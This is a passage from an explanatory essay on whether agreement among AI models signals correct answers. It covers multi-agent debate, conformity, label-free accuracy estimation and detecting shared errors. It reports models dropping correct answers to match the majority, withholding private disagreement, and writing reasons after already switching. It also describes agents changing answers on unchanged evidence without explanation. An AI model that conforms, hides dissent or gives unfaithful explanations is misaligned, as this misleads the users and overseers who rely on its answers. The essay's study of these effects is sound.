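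In this study, staying unanimous through a consultation added almost no evidence that an answer was right. When Qwen's three copies agreed from the start on an English question, they were right 89.9% of the time. When they agreed from the start and still agreed afterwards, the final answer was right 89.8% of the time. In the other five tests, the difference ranged from −0.1 to +2.2 points. But when Qwen's opening vote was two to one and the consultation made it unanimous, the final answer was right only 59.1% of the time. Both kinds of question end with three votes for one answer, so the final count doesn't distinguish them.

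### Deciding when to ask a doctor

A medical system could refer its doubtful answers to a clinician, which researchers call deferral. Agreement is a useful signal for deferral if wrong answers tend to have less of it than right ones. Nguyen and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer had less agreement behind it than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. In the six tests, agreement before the consultation scored between 62 and 69, and agreement after it scored between 54 and 57.

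A rough calculation from the published figures for Qwen in English suggests that the opening vote was split on about half of the questions the system went on to get wrong, but the vote after consultation was split on only about a tenth of them. A hospital that referred every split vote would catch about five times as many mistakes by using the opening votes rather than the later ones.

It would also refer about six times as many questions, so a fairer comparison holds the number of referrals fixed. If the hospital refers the 20% of questions with the least agreement, 10.2% of the remaining answers are wrong when it uses the opening votes and 15.5% when it uses the later votes. Without referrals, 16.7% of the answers are wrong.

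The signal disappears because specialists switched to the majority's answer whether they were right or wrong. A lone dissenter with the right answer switched in 59% to 72% of cases, depending on the model and language, and one with a wrong answer switched in 63% to 78%. To check that this explains the loss, Nguyen and colleagues simulated the second vote. When right and wrong dissenters switched at the same rate, AUROC was between 54 and 57, much as in the real data. When only wrong dissenters switched, it stayed between 61 and 68, although the groups were unanimous about equally often. Convergence therefore does not harm the signal if agents change their votes because they are wrong.

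Using different models didn't solve the problem. On the Vietnamese questions, a group with one copy of each model was unanimous on only 39.6% of questions before consulting, but those answers were right 86.3% of the time, compared with 79.8% for three copies of Qwen. After consulting, the mixed group was unanimous on 78.9% of questions and right on 73.5% of those, barely better than the 72.7% for three Qwens. The small Llama model accounted for most of the new agreement. Consulting raised its own accuracy from 47.5% to 63.1% but made its agreement with the others weaker evidence that they were right.

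The short report did not cause this either. Unanimity still rose from 72.5% to 92.7%, and AUROC still fell from 63 to 55, when three copies of Qwen read one another's full analyses instead. The study was limited to one round of consultation among open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, with Qwen's reasoning mode off.

### How general is the loss?

Code reviewers can converge just as fast. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether 600 programs were correct. When they voted blind, they were unanimous on 25% of the programs. After one round in which each judge saw the others' verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning, almost no disagreement remained. The researchers then replaced one judge's vote with the result of actually running the program, and the majority verdict did not change in any of 2,037 such substitutions. There were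 also few split votes left to show which programs needed checking.

Wang and colleagues studied a medical system that generates eight answers, searches medical texts if they differ, and tries again until all eight match or eight rounds have passed. As Nguyen and colleagues describe the results, agreement in the first round helped to identify wrong final answers, while agreement in the last round was close to useless for this purpose. This is partly because the system keeps going until its answers match, so nearly all final answers are unanimous.

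The reliability of such a stopping rule depends on the task. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), answers on which agents agreed before the final round were right 67.9% to 94.9% of the time. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), agents judged whether documents were relevant to a search. The researchers continued the debate to round five in 651 cases where the agents had agreed after one round. The agreement was stable, and the researchers counted only 3.9% to 5.1% of it as spurious. More rounds didn't reduce that share.

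Debate can raise or lower the rate at which agents agree. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared agents that debated with agents that each corrected their own answers. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B agents reached consensus 67.6% of the time with debate and 46.5% of the time without it. In another of the study's comparisons, debate lowered the rate from 55.2% to 42.3%.

### Three agents worth one vote

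Longer debates take the effect almost to its limit. In Batra and colleagues' twelve-round debates, 94% to 99% of the groups that disagreed at first ended up unanimous, compared with about 36% when the copies reconsidered alone. On the questions with an answer key, the three debaters were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, depending on the model, while three copies that reflected alone were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. The effective-votes formula converts these figures to correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 after debate and 0.21 to 0.38 after reflection.

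The figure for debate follows almost automatically from unanimity, since agents that always give the same answer are always right or wrong together. Ann and Ben, the ideal reasoners with the coin, would also count as one vote after sharing their evidence, and that vote would be better than either of their opening ones. So a value near 1 means that anyone who knows one debater's final answer learns almost nothing from the other two, but it doesn't show that the debate did harm.

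Any improvement in the single remaining vote has to be measured separately. In the main three-round runs, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the opening answers for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, and the gain for Llama-3.1-8B was too small to be conclusive. Unanimous wrong answers were more common after debate than after solitary reflection, by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. Groups that started two to one and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

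### Why models give way

To find out when an answer changes, Batra and colleagues made each copy answer after it had read the others' messages but before it had written any reasoning. In cases where Qwen went on to change its answer, it already chose the answer it would later argue for 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when it changed its answer during solitary reflection. The gap was similar for Gemma (48.5% against 12.6%) and smaller for Llama (52.4% against 35.4%). After an exchange, then, models often write their reasoning after they have already made the change it appears to explain.

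Arguments still matter. When the researchers showed Qwen either the other copies' reasoning or only their final answers, the reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect. The text a copy reads influences it more than the text it then writes.

Labels also affect which answer a model chooses. The researchers swapped the labels on two messages, so that another copy's text appeared as the model's own earlier opinion. This multiplied the odds that the model would choose that text's answer over the other one by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model, although the text was unchanged. In another test, describing the other agent as having a strong rather than a poor record on similar questions multiplied the odds by 1.8 to 6.7. Describing it as a professor rather than a member of the public multiplied them by 1.01 to 2.2. The three models are small, so these numbers may not carry over to the strongest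 ones. Still, a user who introduces a pasted reply with "a more accurate model disagrees" could be adding to the pressure to agree.

Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested such framing directly in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They kept the debate procedure the same and added a few sentences to each agent's standing instructions describing how the agents related to one another. In one version, the sentences described how each agent should respond to the others' opinions and proposals, and the relations were either all negative or all positive. Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B and Mixtral-8x22B then debated 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro.

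| Outcome, as a share of questions on which the agents first disagreed | All relations negative | All relations positive |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous in the end | 33.8% | 76.9% |
| Unanimous and right | 22.6% | 44.9% |
| Unanimous and wrong | 11.2% | 32.0% |

The friendlier wording doubled the number of disputes that ended in a right consensus and nearly tripled the number that ended in a wrong one, so the share of consensus answers that were right fell from 66.9% to 58.4%. The group's overall accuracy was still higher with positive relations than with negative ones. In this case, agreement became weaker evidence even though the answers improved.

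The extra wrong agreement came from disputes in which the majority was wrong at the start or all three agents differed. When two of the three agents started with the right answer, only 1.9% of disputes ended in wrong consensus under positive relations, and 2.8% under negative ones.

Neither wording is a natural baseline. Across two model groups, two benchmarks and three kinds of relation, fully positive instructions gave lower accuracy than saying nothing about relations in 10 of 12 comparisons. Telling the agents that their relations were neutral lowered accuracy in all 12. Shen and colleagues recommend leaving relations out of the instructions when accuracy is the goal, unless a test on the task shows that including them helps.

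### When a correct minority can win

A minority can correct a group only if its members don't always give way to the majority. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to work out when a minority can do this. Agents choose between a right and a wrong answer, and two quantities describe the group. Single-agent accuracy, p, is the probability that an agent is right before the discussion. The withholding rate, c, is how often an agent whose own answer differs from the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.

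An agent that withholds its answer adopts the one it stated with probability a. An agent that states its dissent may reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which reconsidering moves agents towards the right answer. Now suppose that almost everyone is wrong. In each round, the small correct minority shrinks by a share ca, because some of its members adopt the majority's answer, and grows by a share (1 − c)γ, because open dissent corrects others. It grows overall only if c is below the critical rate

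c* = γ / (γ + a)

If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the critical withholding rate is about 55%. At a rate of 30%, the minority at first grows by 27% a round, and at 80% it shrinks by 28%.

Below the critical rate, discussion can lead a group to the right answer even if most of its members started out wrong. Above it, the group can settle on either answer, depending on p. A group that starts out mostly wrong is then likely to agree unanimously on the wrong answer. If reconsidering tends to lead agents away from the truth, γ is negative, and no amount of openness can save a small correct minority.

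The threshold exists only when each agent sees at least three others. If an agent sees only one other, the other agent's answer is the whole visible majority. The formula therefore can't give a critical rate for two chatbots, though either may still drop a correct answer without defending it.

To estimate the rates for real models, Mansuri and colleagues asked each agent for a public answer and, in a separate query, for a private answer that nobody else would see. They counted an agent as withholding whenever its previous private answer differed from the majority's and its next public answer matched the majority's. This count includes agents that a good argument had just persuaded, as well as agents that still disagreed but didn't say so.

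In the main experiment, each agent had different clues, and the group could find the answer only by pooling them. Across nine models, groups gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate was above the critical rate. The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks. Agents withheld more when told to value cohesion and less when told to answer honestly. Forcing agents to withhold every time nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Forbidding withholding helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models in that test already gave the same answers in private as in public.

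Switching off the reasoning mode increased the gain from discussion. With reasoning on, models more often adopted the majority's answer in private as well, and they mainly shared clues that supported their own choice. The mathematical model underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong start. Those recoveries happened when a model revealed a hidden clue, so new evidence can correct a group even when a count of its members' opinions predicts a wrong answer.

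### A threshold for conformity

Agents can reach unanimity even when there is nothing to be right about. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a model that physicists use for magnets, where many small interactions can suddenly line up. Suppose that a large group chooses between two options and that nobody has a preference. Let m be the share choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second. In the next round it becomes

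new m = tanh(Km)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. K is the strength of conformity multiplied by the number of other agents that each agent sees, divided by the temperature.

Suppose 60% choose the first option, so m is 0.2. If K is 0.5, the share falls to 55% and then to about 52%, and the lead fades. If K is 2, the share rises to 69%, 82% and 93% over three rounds. The threshold between these two outcomes is K = 1, though in groups of three to ten agents the change is gradual rather than sudden. If the agents share a slight bias, it determines which option wins.

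Okawa tested this by having copies of a model choose between the symbols O and I, or assign tasks to "Jane" or "John". At low temperature, a weak bias produced near-unanimity within a few rounds. These choices have no correct answer, so the experiments show how a weak bias becomes a consensus, not how often a consensus is false. Copies of GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern when they judged which of two chatbot replies was better. At low temperature, they quickly agreed that replies written by GPT-3.5 were better, and their verdicts matched human ratings less often.

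Groups of three different models leaned toward the majority less than groups of three copies of one model. The conformity estimate also varied by model. It was highest for DeepSeek and below zero for the GPT models, so the GPT models didn't follow the majority in these tasks. Conformity in one pair of systems is therefore weak evidence of how much another pair will conform.

### Agreed answers without agreed reasons

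Suppose three agents all correctly recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. The first says atropine stimulates a receptor in the heart, the second says it blocks a different receptor, and the third says it inhibits an enzyme. Wang and Yang (2026) use this example in *The Consistency Illusion* to show that a unanimous answer can rest on incompatible explanations. Only the second explanation is correct, so the other two agents were right for the wrong reason and might fail on a question about how the drug works.

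Wang and Yang had three copies of Qwen2.5-72B debate about 1,000 medical questions from two benchmarks. When agents agreed on an answer, software split their explanations into steps, matched each step with the closest one in the other agent's explanation, and looked for contradictions. On the benchmark with more answer options, one round of debate cut the share of contradictory steps from 14.4% to 5.4% but didn't change accuracy. The explanations also became slightly less similar, with their similarity score falling from 0.801 to 0.769, and covered fewer of the points that medical experts considered necessary.

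The drop in contradictions is uncertain because the analysis left out the 14.2% of questions that had no majority answer after the debate. Those questions were probably harder than the rest, and if every one of them had been full of contradictions, the rate would have risen.

Differences between explanations aren't always a bad sign either. Two sound arguments for an answer can support it better than one argument stated twice, yet the study classes different but compatible reasoning as a severe failure. The atropine case is worse because the explanations can't all be true.

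To make agents engage with each other's reasons, Wang and Yang required each claim to name a supporting medical fact. In the debate round, each agent had to agree with, dispute or extend a specific claim by another. Similarity then rose to 0.914, but contradictions fell only from 13.7% to 12.7%, apparently because the format exposed conflicts that vague prose would have hidden. The format makes reasons easier to inspect, but it didn't improve accuracy, which was 2.4 points lower than after ordinary debate, a difference that could be due to chance.

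### Debaters who both expect to win

Some exchanges have the opposite problem. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, assigned ten models to opposite sides of policy debates. In each of 60 debates, both models wrote three speeches and, after each one, privately estimated their chance of winning. Since only one side can win, the two estimates should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% at the end, when each side had read most of the other's case. In 61.7% of the debates, both models finished at 75% or more.

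The bias persisted when models debated copies of themselves, so stronger opponents can't explain it. In those debates, average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the researchers told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence started at 50% but still rose to 57.1%.

The models had to defend a side, and they were predicting a win rather than judging whether a claim was true, so the results don't contradict those on conformity. They suggest that the set-up strongly influences whether an exchange ends in agreement or deadlock. Rising confidence is also a poor substitute for the lost disagreement, because both sides can become more confident when at most one of them should.

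### What to keep from an exchange

The opening answers are the most useful thing to save, and saving them takes no extra work. In the medical study, they also helped identify unnecessary consultations. When the system consulted only if the three opening votes differed, its accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full procedure's, and it averaged 4.5 to 7 model calls per question instead of nine.

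Comparing the votes before and after critique also shows which agents changed their answers. Nguyen and colleagues found that checking whether any agent had changed its vote gave an AUROC of 59 to 67, close to that of the opening votes. *SVR-MAD* (2026) scored agents by how often they kept their answer after debating others. On hard questions, where few agents had started out right, this score identified a correct agent more reliably than the agents' confidence before the debate. However, an agent that never changed its answer would get a perfect score even if it was wrong.

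The reason for each change also matters. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes three GPT-5.2 agents that considered whether cancer surgery goes worse in July, when new doctors start work. They chose three different options in the first round but all chose the same one in the second, and the agent that combined their views switched to it too. They cited the same findings in both rounds, and the combining agent didn't explain why unchanged evidence now supported a different answer. To someone who saw only the second round, the consensus would look well supported.

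The interrupted copies in the experiment by Batra and colleagues suggest that a model may produce its stated reason after it has settled on an answer. The reasons worth keeping are therefore those that someone can check without trusting the model, such as a quotation from the revised label. If one chatbot changes its answer from 14 days to 28 and gives as its reason that the other's analysis was "thorough and convincing", the user still has only the other chatbot's analysis to support 28 days, and a record that the first chatbot originally answered 14.

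## Can a shared error be detected without an answer key?

Comparing the two chatbots' saved opening answers can alert the user to a possible error only if the answers differ. If both chatbots answered "28 days" before reading each other's replies, the user has no disagreement to investigate. A long record of past answers shows how often the two systems agree, but on yes/no questions that rate doesn't determine how often they are right.

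Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, write the agreement rate of two systems as

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the systems' error rates and e₁₂ is their rate of joint error. Without an answer key, a user can observe only the left side, which leaves one equation with three unknowns. The table shows three pairs of equally accurate systems that would all agree on 80.8% of questions.

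| Accuracy of each system | Error correlation | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0 | 99% |
| 80% | 0.4 | 87% |
| 60% | 0.6 | 62% |

Collecting another million answers would make the 80.8% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which row is true. Even two systems that were right only 11% of the time could agree this often, because swapping every right answer with a wrong one leaves the agreement rate unchanged. Grading a sample of the answers would settle the question, as it did when Chen counted the problems that all 67 models missed. Several methods are meant to work without an answer key, but each relies on an assumption instead.

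### Estimating accuracy from three or more systems

A third system makes the problem solvable if all three make errors independently and are right more often than wrong. Write a₁₂ for the agreement rate of systems 1 and 2, and so on. For independent errors, the equation above becomes 2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂), and combining the three pairs gives

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

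Suppose A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. For A, the right side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Its square root, 1 − 2e₁, is 0.8, so A is wrong 10% of the time. The same calculation shows that B is wrong 20% of the time and C 30%.

The result can be badly wrong if two of the systems share errors. Suppose A, B and C are each right 80% of the time, A's and B's errors have a correlation of 0.4, and C's errors are independent of both. A and B then agree on 80.8% of questions, while each agrees with C on 68%. From these rates, the formula estimates that A and B are each 89% accurate and that C, the only system that provides an independent check, is 73% accurate.

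*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) had already described a more general method, which lets an observer's error rate depend on the true answer. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's. It then estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, uses them to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. One of the paper's examples used five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery.

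Walter and Irwig (1988) explain in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* why this approach also needs at least three observers. Two observers sort cases into four groups (yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no), and once the total is known, only three of the four counts can vary. But there are five unknowns: how common the condition is, how often each observer misses it, and how often each reports it when it is absent. With three observers, seven counts can vary and there are seven unknowns.

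Walter and Irwig applied the method to chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers, which three readers had checked for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The method estimated that the first and third readers missed about a quarter of the true cases and the second about 36%. The second reader may have been less accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that the first and third may instead have made the same errors, which would make them look more accurate than they were, like A and B in the example. With only three readers, the method uses all the counts to make its estimates, leaving none to test which explanation is right. A fourth reader would allow a test of whether the readers' errors were independent, but such tests often miss real dependence, and a failed test may have causes other than dependence.

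Platanios and colleagues also dropped the assumption of independence. Their method considers all the sets of error rates that would produce the observed agreement and chooses the one in which errors are closest to independent. They tested it on four simple classifiers that judged whether phrases named, for example, a river or a bird. The estimated error rates were off by 0.5 percentage points on average. When a test used three of the classifiers and assumed full independence, the estimates were off by 2.8 points, and some were impossible. On a second task with brain scans, the new method was off by 4.4 points with eight classifiers and by 11 with four.

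The method still assumes that the explanation with the least dependence between systems is the right one. If three systems are each 80% accurate and every pair has an error correlation of 0.4, each pair agrees on 80.8% of questions. Three independent systems with about 89% accuracy would agree equally often, so the method would choose 89%. It probably did well on the phrases partly because the classifiers used different evidence, such as a phrase's spelling or the verbs that appeared near it, whereas two language models may have learned from the same pages.

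Researchers who evaluate medical tests have the same difficulty when no test is definitive. Two tests that measure the same substance in the blood can fail on the same patients. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends using knowledge of how the tests work to decide in advance which ones depend on each other. Users of commercial language models rarely have comparable knowledge of how the models work.

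### Errors common to every judge

The problem remains when judges give scores instead of yes/no answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) treats each AI judge's score as the true quality of a response plus an error. If every judge gives a response 8 out of 10, its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 and every judge may have overrated it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores can never distinguish these cases, because adding an amount to the assumed quality and subtracting it from every judge's assumed error leaves the scores the same.

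Disagreement between judges measures only the errors they don't share. Suppose two judges share an error with a variance of 4, and each also has a separate error with a variance of 1. The error of their average score has a variance of 4 + 1/2 = 4.5. If two other judges share no error but each has a separate error with a variance of 9, the error of their average also has a variance of 9/2 = 4.5. The two averages are equally unreliable, but the second pair's scores show nine times as much disagreement, measured by variance. Expanding each pair to 100 judges of the same kind would reduce the variance of the average's error only to 4.01 for the first group, but to 0.09 for the second.

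*Wrong Together* (2026) studied AI simulations of how people in different countries answer questions, and found that 58% of the variance in the simulators' errors was common to all of them. Disagreement between the simulators couldn't reveal this shared error, because moving every simulator's result by the same amount left the measured disagreement unchanged. About two-thirds of the shared part was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when the researchers compared countries. Those comparisons were therefore somewhat more accurate than the simulated results for each country, but they still contained the rest of the shared error.

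Afrin and Shihab conclude that researchers need either further assumptions or an outside reference point, called an anchor, to measure the shared error. *CARE* (2026) relies on further assumptions and models factors that might sway all the judges at once, such as a response's length or formality. *JABER* (2026) considers two explanations whenever judges agree, that the label is right or that the judges share a bias, and updates the probability of each as new judgments come in.

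A stronger AI judge is a poor anchor on its own. If the panel gives a response 8 and the stronger judge gives it 6, the panel may have overrated it or the stronger judge may have underrated it. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in the anchor is indistinguishable from an error shared by the whole panel. Two anchors solve this if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's, because the anchors' errors then cancel out on average when researchers combine the two sets of measurements. Such independence is more plausible for a program that checks answers exactly and a separate AI judge than for two related language models.

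### Contradictions that prove a shared error

Logic can sometimes prove that a system is wrong even when no one knows the right answer. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) estimated classifiers' accuracy partly from the logical constraints they violated. For example, if two categories exclude each other and classifiers put one item in both, at least one classification must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues use contradictions to prove that two models share an error.

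Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. The models judged short factual statements, answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions, yes/no questions about a passage, inferences from one text to another, and claims about whether film reviews were positive. No model had access to another's verdict. The researchers call it false agreement when two models accept the same false claim, and they measure it as a share of all false claims. False agreement is a shared error, and the joint-error formula applies to it.

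One method for detecting some shared errors without an answer key pairs each claim with an opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. In one pair, the first claim is that 61 is smaller than 72, and the second is that 61 is larger. Each model judges the two claims separately.

| Claims that both models accept | Do they share an error? | Can anyone tell without checking the arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|
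| "Smaller" and "larger" | Yes | Yes, because the claims can't both be true |
| Only "larger" | Yes | No |
| Only "smaller" | No | No |

The share of pairs in the first row is the consistency floor. The rate of false agreement can't be lower than this, however the models' errors depend on each other. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so the rate of false agreement is 10%. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the floor is 6%. The floor misses the other 4 errors because the models' verdicts would look the same if the claim they accepted were true.

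There is also a guaranteed upper limit, but it is rarely useful. Suppose that in 80 of the other pairs, the two models accept only the true claim. An observer without a key then sees 6 contradictions and 84 pairs in which both models accept the same single claim. All 84 claims could be false, so the observer knows only that the rate of false agreement is between 6% and 90%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the verdicts alone can't narrow this range.

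A Dawid–Skene estimate gives a lower ceiling on the rate of false agreement, but the actual rate can exceed it, as it did for 51 of 78 model pairs on the film reviews. The estimate assumes that the models make errors independently, so it treats agreement on a false claim as evidence that the claim is true.

At first the floor seemed to account for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. But the models were biased towards saying yes, which made them accept both claims in a pair unusually often. When Gorbett and colleagues corrected for this by raising the threshold for a yes, the floor accounted for 30% to 78%. After the correction, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted on three of the datasets were false, and the floor showed that at least 2% to 11% were false.

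Models that rarely contradict themselves can still be wrong together, so a low floor is not reassuring in itself. The user with the vial could ask each chatbot, in separate conversations, whether the medicine keeps for at least 28 days and whether it must be thrown away sooner. If both chatbots said yes to both questions, they would certainly share an error, since those answers contradict each other. If both had learned 28 days from the same outdated leaflet, they would probably answer consistently, and the test would miss the error. The questions also need careful wording, because if both claims were true, correct answers would look like a shared error.

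### Different families and internal activations

Two models could give the same wrong answer while processing the claim differently, so a disagreement might show in their internal states even when their answers match. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that predict whether a claim is true from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. Researchers train probes on claims with known answers. The study used mass-mean probes, which compare a claim's activations with the averages for true and false claims, and logistic probes, which learn how much weight to give each activation.

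The table splits false agreement into the two terms of the joint-error formula. The comparison of outputs with probes includes all pairs and adjusts the outputs so that they accept as many claims as the probes do. The comparison of families uses probes and includes only the three families with more than one model. All probes in the table are mass-mean probes.

| Comparison | False agreement | Expected from error rates alone | Added by correlation |
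|---|---|---|---|
| Text outputs | 13.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Probes | 9.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| Two models from one family | 9.8% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Models from different families | 8.9% | 5.1% | 3.8% |

Probes reduced false agreement almost entirely because they were more accurate. Their errors were no less correlated than those of the outputs (0.28 against 0.25), though the comparison isn't perfectly fair because only the probes were trained on labelled examples. The shared errors that remained were also harder to prove, since probes more often accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. On three of the four datasets with paired claims, the floor detected only 5% to 39% of the probes' false agreement.

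Choosing models from different families made their errors less correlated. Across all pairs, the average correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 with mass-mean probes, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so reducing the correlation modestly has little effect, and a less accurate second model can cancel the benefit.

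Individual pairs differed far more, with false agreement rates from 0.5% to 29%. A user would therefore learn more about a pair of models by grading even a small sample of their answers than by knowing which model families they belong to.

### Finding the suspicious agreements

The consistency floor shows that some agreed claims are wrong, but it can't rank the rest. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector on the activations of both models to pick out shared errors among the claims that both models' probes accepted. They scored it with AUROC, which here is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. This is the same measure used for the medical agents, but here it is on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

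With mass-mean probes, the detector scored 0.82 on average when it was trained on examples from the same dataset as the test. On the short factual statements, a person who reviewed the most suspicious 10% of agreed claims would have found 78% of the shared errors, but 38% if the detector had been trained only on other datasets.

On unfamiliar datasets, the average score was 0.64 with mass-mean probes and 0.66 with logistic probes. Some scores were worse than chance, and one was 0.11, so that detector usually rated true claims as more suspicious than false ones. A detector that works well on factual statements could therefore mislead someone who used it on legal or medical questions without testing it on them first.

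The detector's success doesn't contradict Afrin and Shihab's proof, which applies only to scores, because the detector also used activations and needed an answer key for training. It didn't need to compare the two models, since a detector that used only the better model's activations did slightly better than one that used both. Ranking the same claims with the two models' logistic probes, which were trained only to recognise true claims, did better still, scoring 0.90. More accurate probes therefore helped more than looking for patterns that appear only when both models' activations are combined.

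The probes' confidence can help detect shared errors even when no labelled examples of such errors are available. One score measures how close the less confident of the two probes came to rejecting the claim. It reached 0.77 with logistic probes and 0.71 with mass-mean probes, both better than the trained detector achieved on unfamiliar datasets. But the probes themselves need labelled examples, and reading activations requires access to a model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

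### How likely a second model finds the answer

A second model can also check an answer without writing one of its own. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) give the second model the question and the first model's answer, then record the probability the second model assigns to each token of the answer. In their example, Llama-3-8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B assigns a low probability to "1942", which suggests that the answer may be wrong.

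Their main signal, cross-model perplexity, is

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the second model's probability for each token in turn. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10, the same as if each token had a probability of one in ten. A second signal, cross-model entropy, measures how widely the second model spreads its probability over possible tokens. A model that is sure the year was 1941 gives "1942" a high perplexity but has low entropy at that point, while a model with no idea of the year has high entropy.

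Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting the first model's errors, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The gain was smaller on school mathematics (0.62 against 0.58). On trivia questions without a supporting passage, the first model's own uncertainty detected errors better than perplexity did.

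Having the second model answer the question and comparing the two answers worked at least as well as perplexity on every benchmark. On school mathematics it scored 0.90, far above perplexity, in a comparison limited to pairs in which one model was clearly more accurate. Perplexity takes much less computation, though, because reading an answer takes less than writing one. Asking the second model whether the answer was true and taking its probability of saying "yes" worked worst. This scored 0.52 on MMLU, barely better than guessing, though larger models that reason before they reply might do better.

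Disagreement of any kind mostly helps find errors that only one model makes. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a software project in which a faulty translation had already passed as correct. The developers found the fault only because they tried a second model to save money and it behaved differently on that part of the program.

Perplexity can occasionally give a warning when the two models' answers match. If the second chatbot would also say 28 days but gives that answer a probability of only 55%, the answer's perplexity is about 1.8, compared with 1.01 if the probability is 99%. But perplexity gives no warning when both models give the same error a high probability. A chatbot that had learned 28 days from the outdated leaflet would give that answer a high probability, just as it would if the leaflet were right. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, perplexity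 scored 0.42, slightly worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. The two models were about equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that they lacked the same knowledge. Unusual wording may also have contributed, because a correct answer gets a high perplexity if the second model gives its phrasing a low probability.

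## What makes agreement between two systems worth more?

Agreement supports an answer when the second source differs from the first in a way that would have exposed a likely error. Other differences add little, even if they are large. For example, if two chatbots both learned the figure of 28 days from an outdated medicine leaflet, a third chatbot may well repeat the mistake, while the medicine's current label would expose it.

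### Ruling out other explanations

Scientists call a result robust if they keep getting it by different means. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach (2018) asks which differences between the means matter. One of his main examples begins in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water. The pollen's unusual shape might have caused the motion, so Brown tried other pollens, which also moved. To test whether the cause might be a vital force in living matter, he tried powdered minerals, and they moved too. Later physicists changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin could conclude that invisible movements within the liquid caused the jittering.

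On Schupbach's account, a new test adds support if it can rule out an explanation that the earlier tests did not. We should expect the same result again if the favoured explanation is true, and a different one if the rival is true. Testing another species of pollen could not rule out the vital force, but testing a single mineral could.

Such tests don't need to have independent errors. Brown's experiments with pollen and with minerals shared most of their set-up, so a fault in how he suspended the particles could have spoiled both. But the mineral test still differed in the one respect that mattered, because minerals aren't alive. Similarly, the average error correlation between two chatbots describes their answers to many questions, and doesn't show whether the second would have caught the most likely mistake on a particular question.

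Suppose both chatbots have said 28 days. The user now sees an 80% chance that 28 is right, a 15% chance that both relied on an outdated leaflet, and a 5% chance that both confused the medicine with another of a similar name. The table compares three further checks. Its middle columns give the assumed chance that each check produces 28 again.

| Further check | If 28 is right | If the leaflet is outdated | If they confused the medicines | Chance that 28 is right if the check gives 28 |
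|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a third chatbot | 95% | 90% | 50% | 83% |
| Ask again with the exact product code | 95% | 90% | 5% | 85% |
| Read the manufacturer's current label | 95% | 5% | 5% | 99% |

The product code helps slightly more than a new chatbot, because it nearly eliminates one of the two rival explanations. The label eliminates both. This method covers only the explanations someone has thought of. If the chatbots are wrong for a reason missing from the table, a check would expose it only by chance.

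### Climate models that share code

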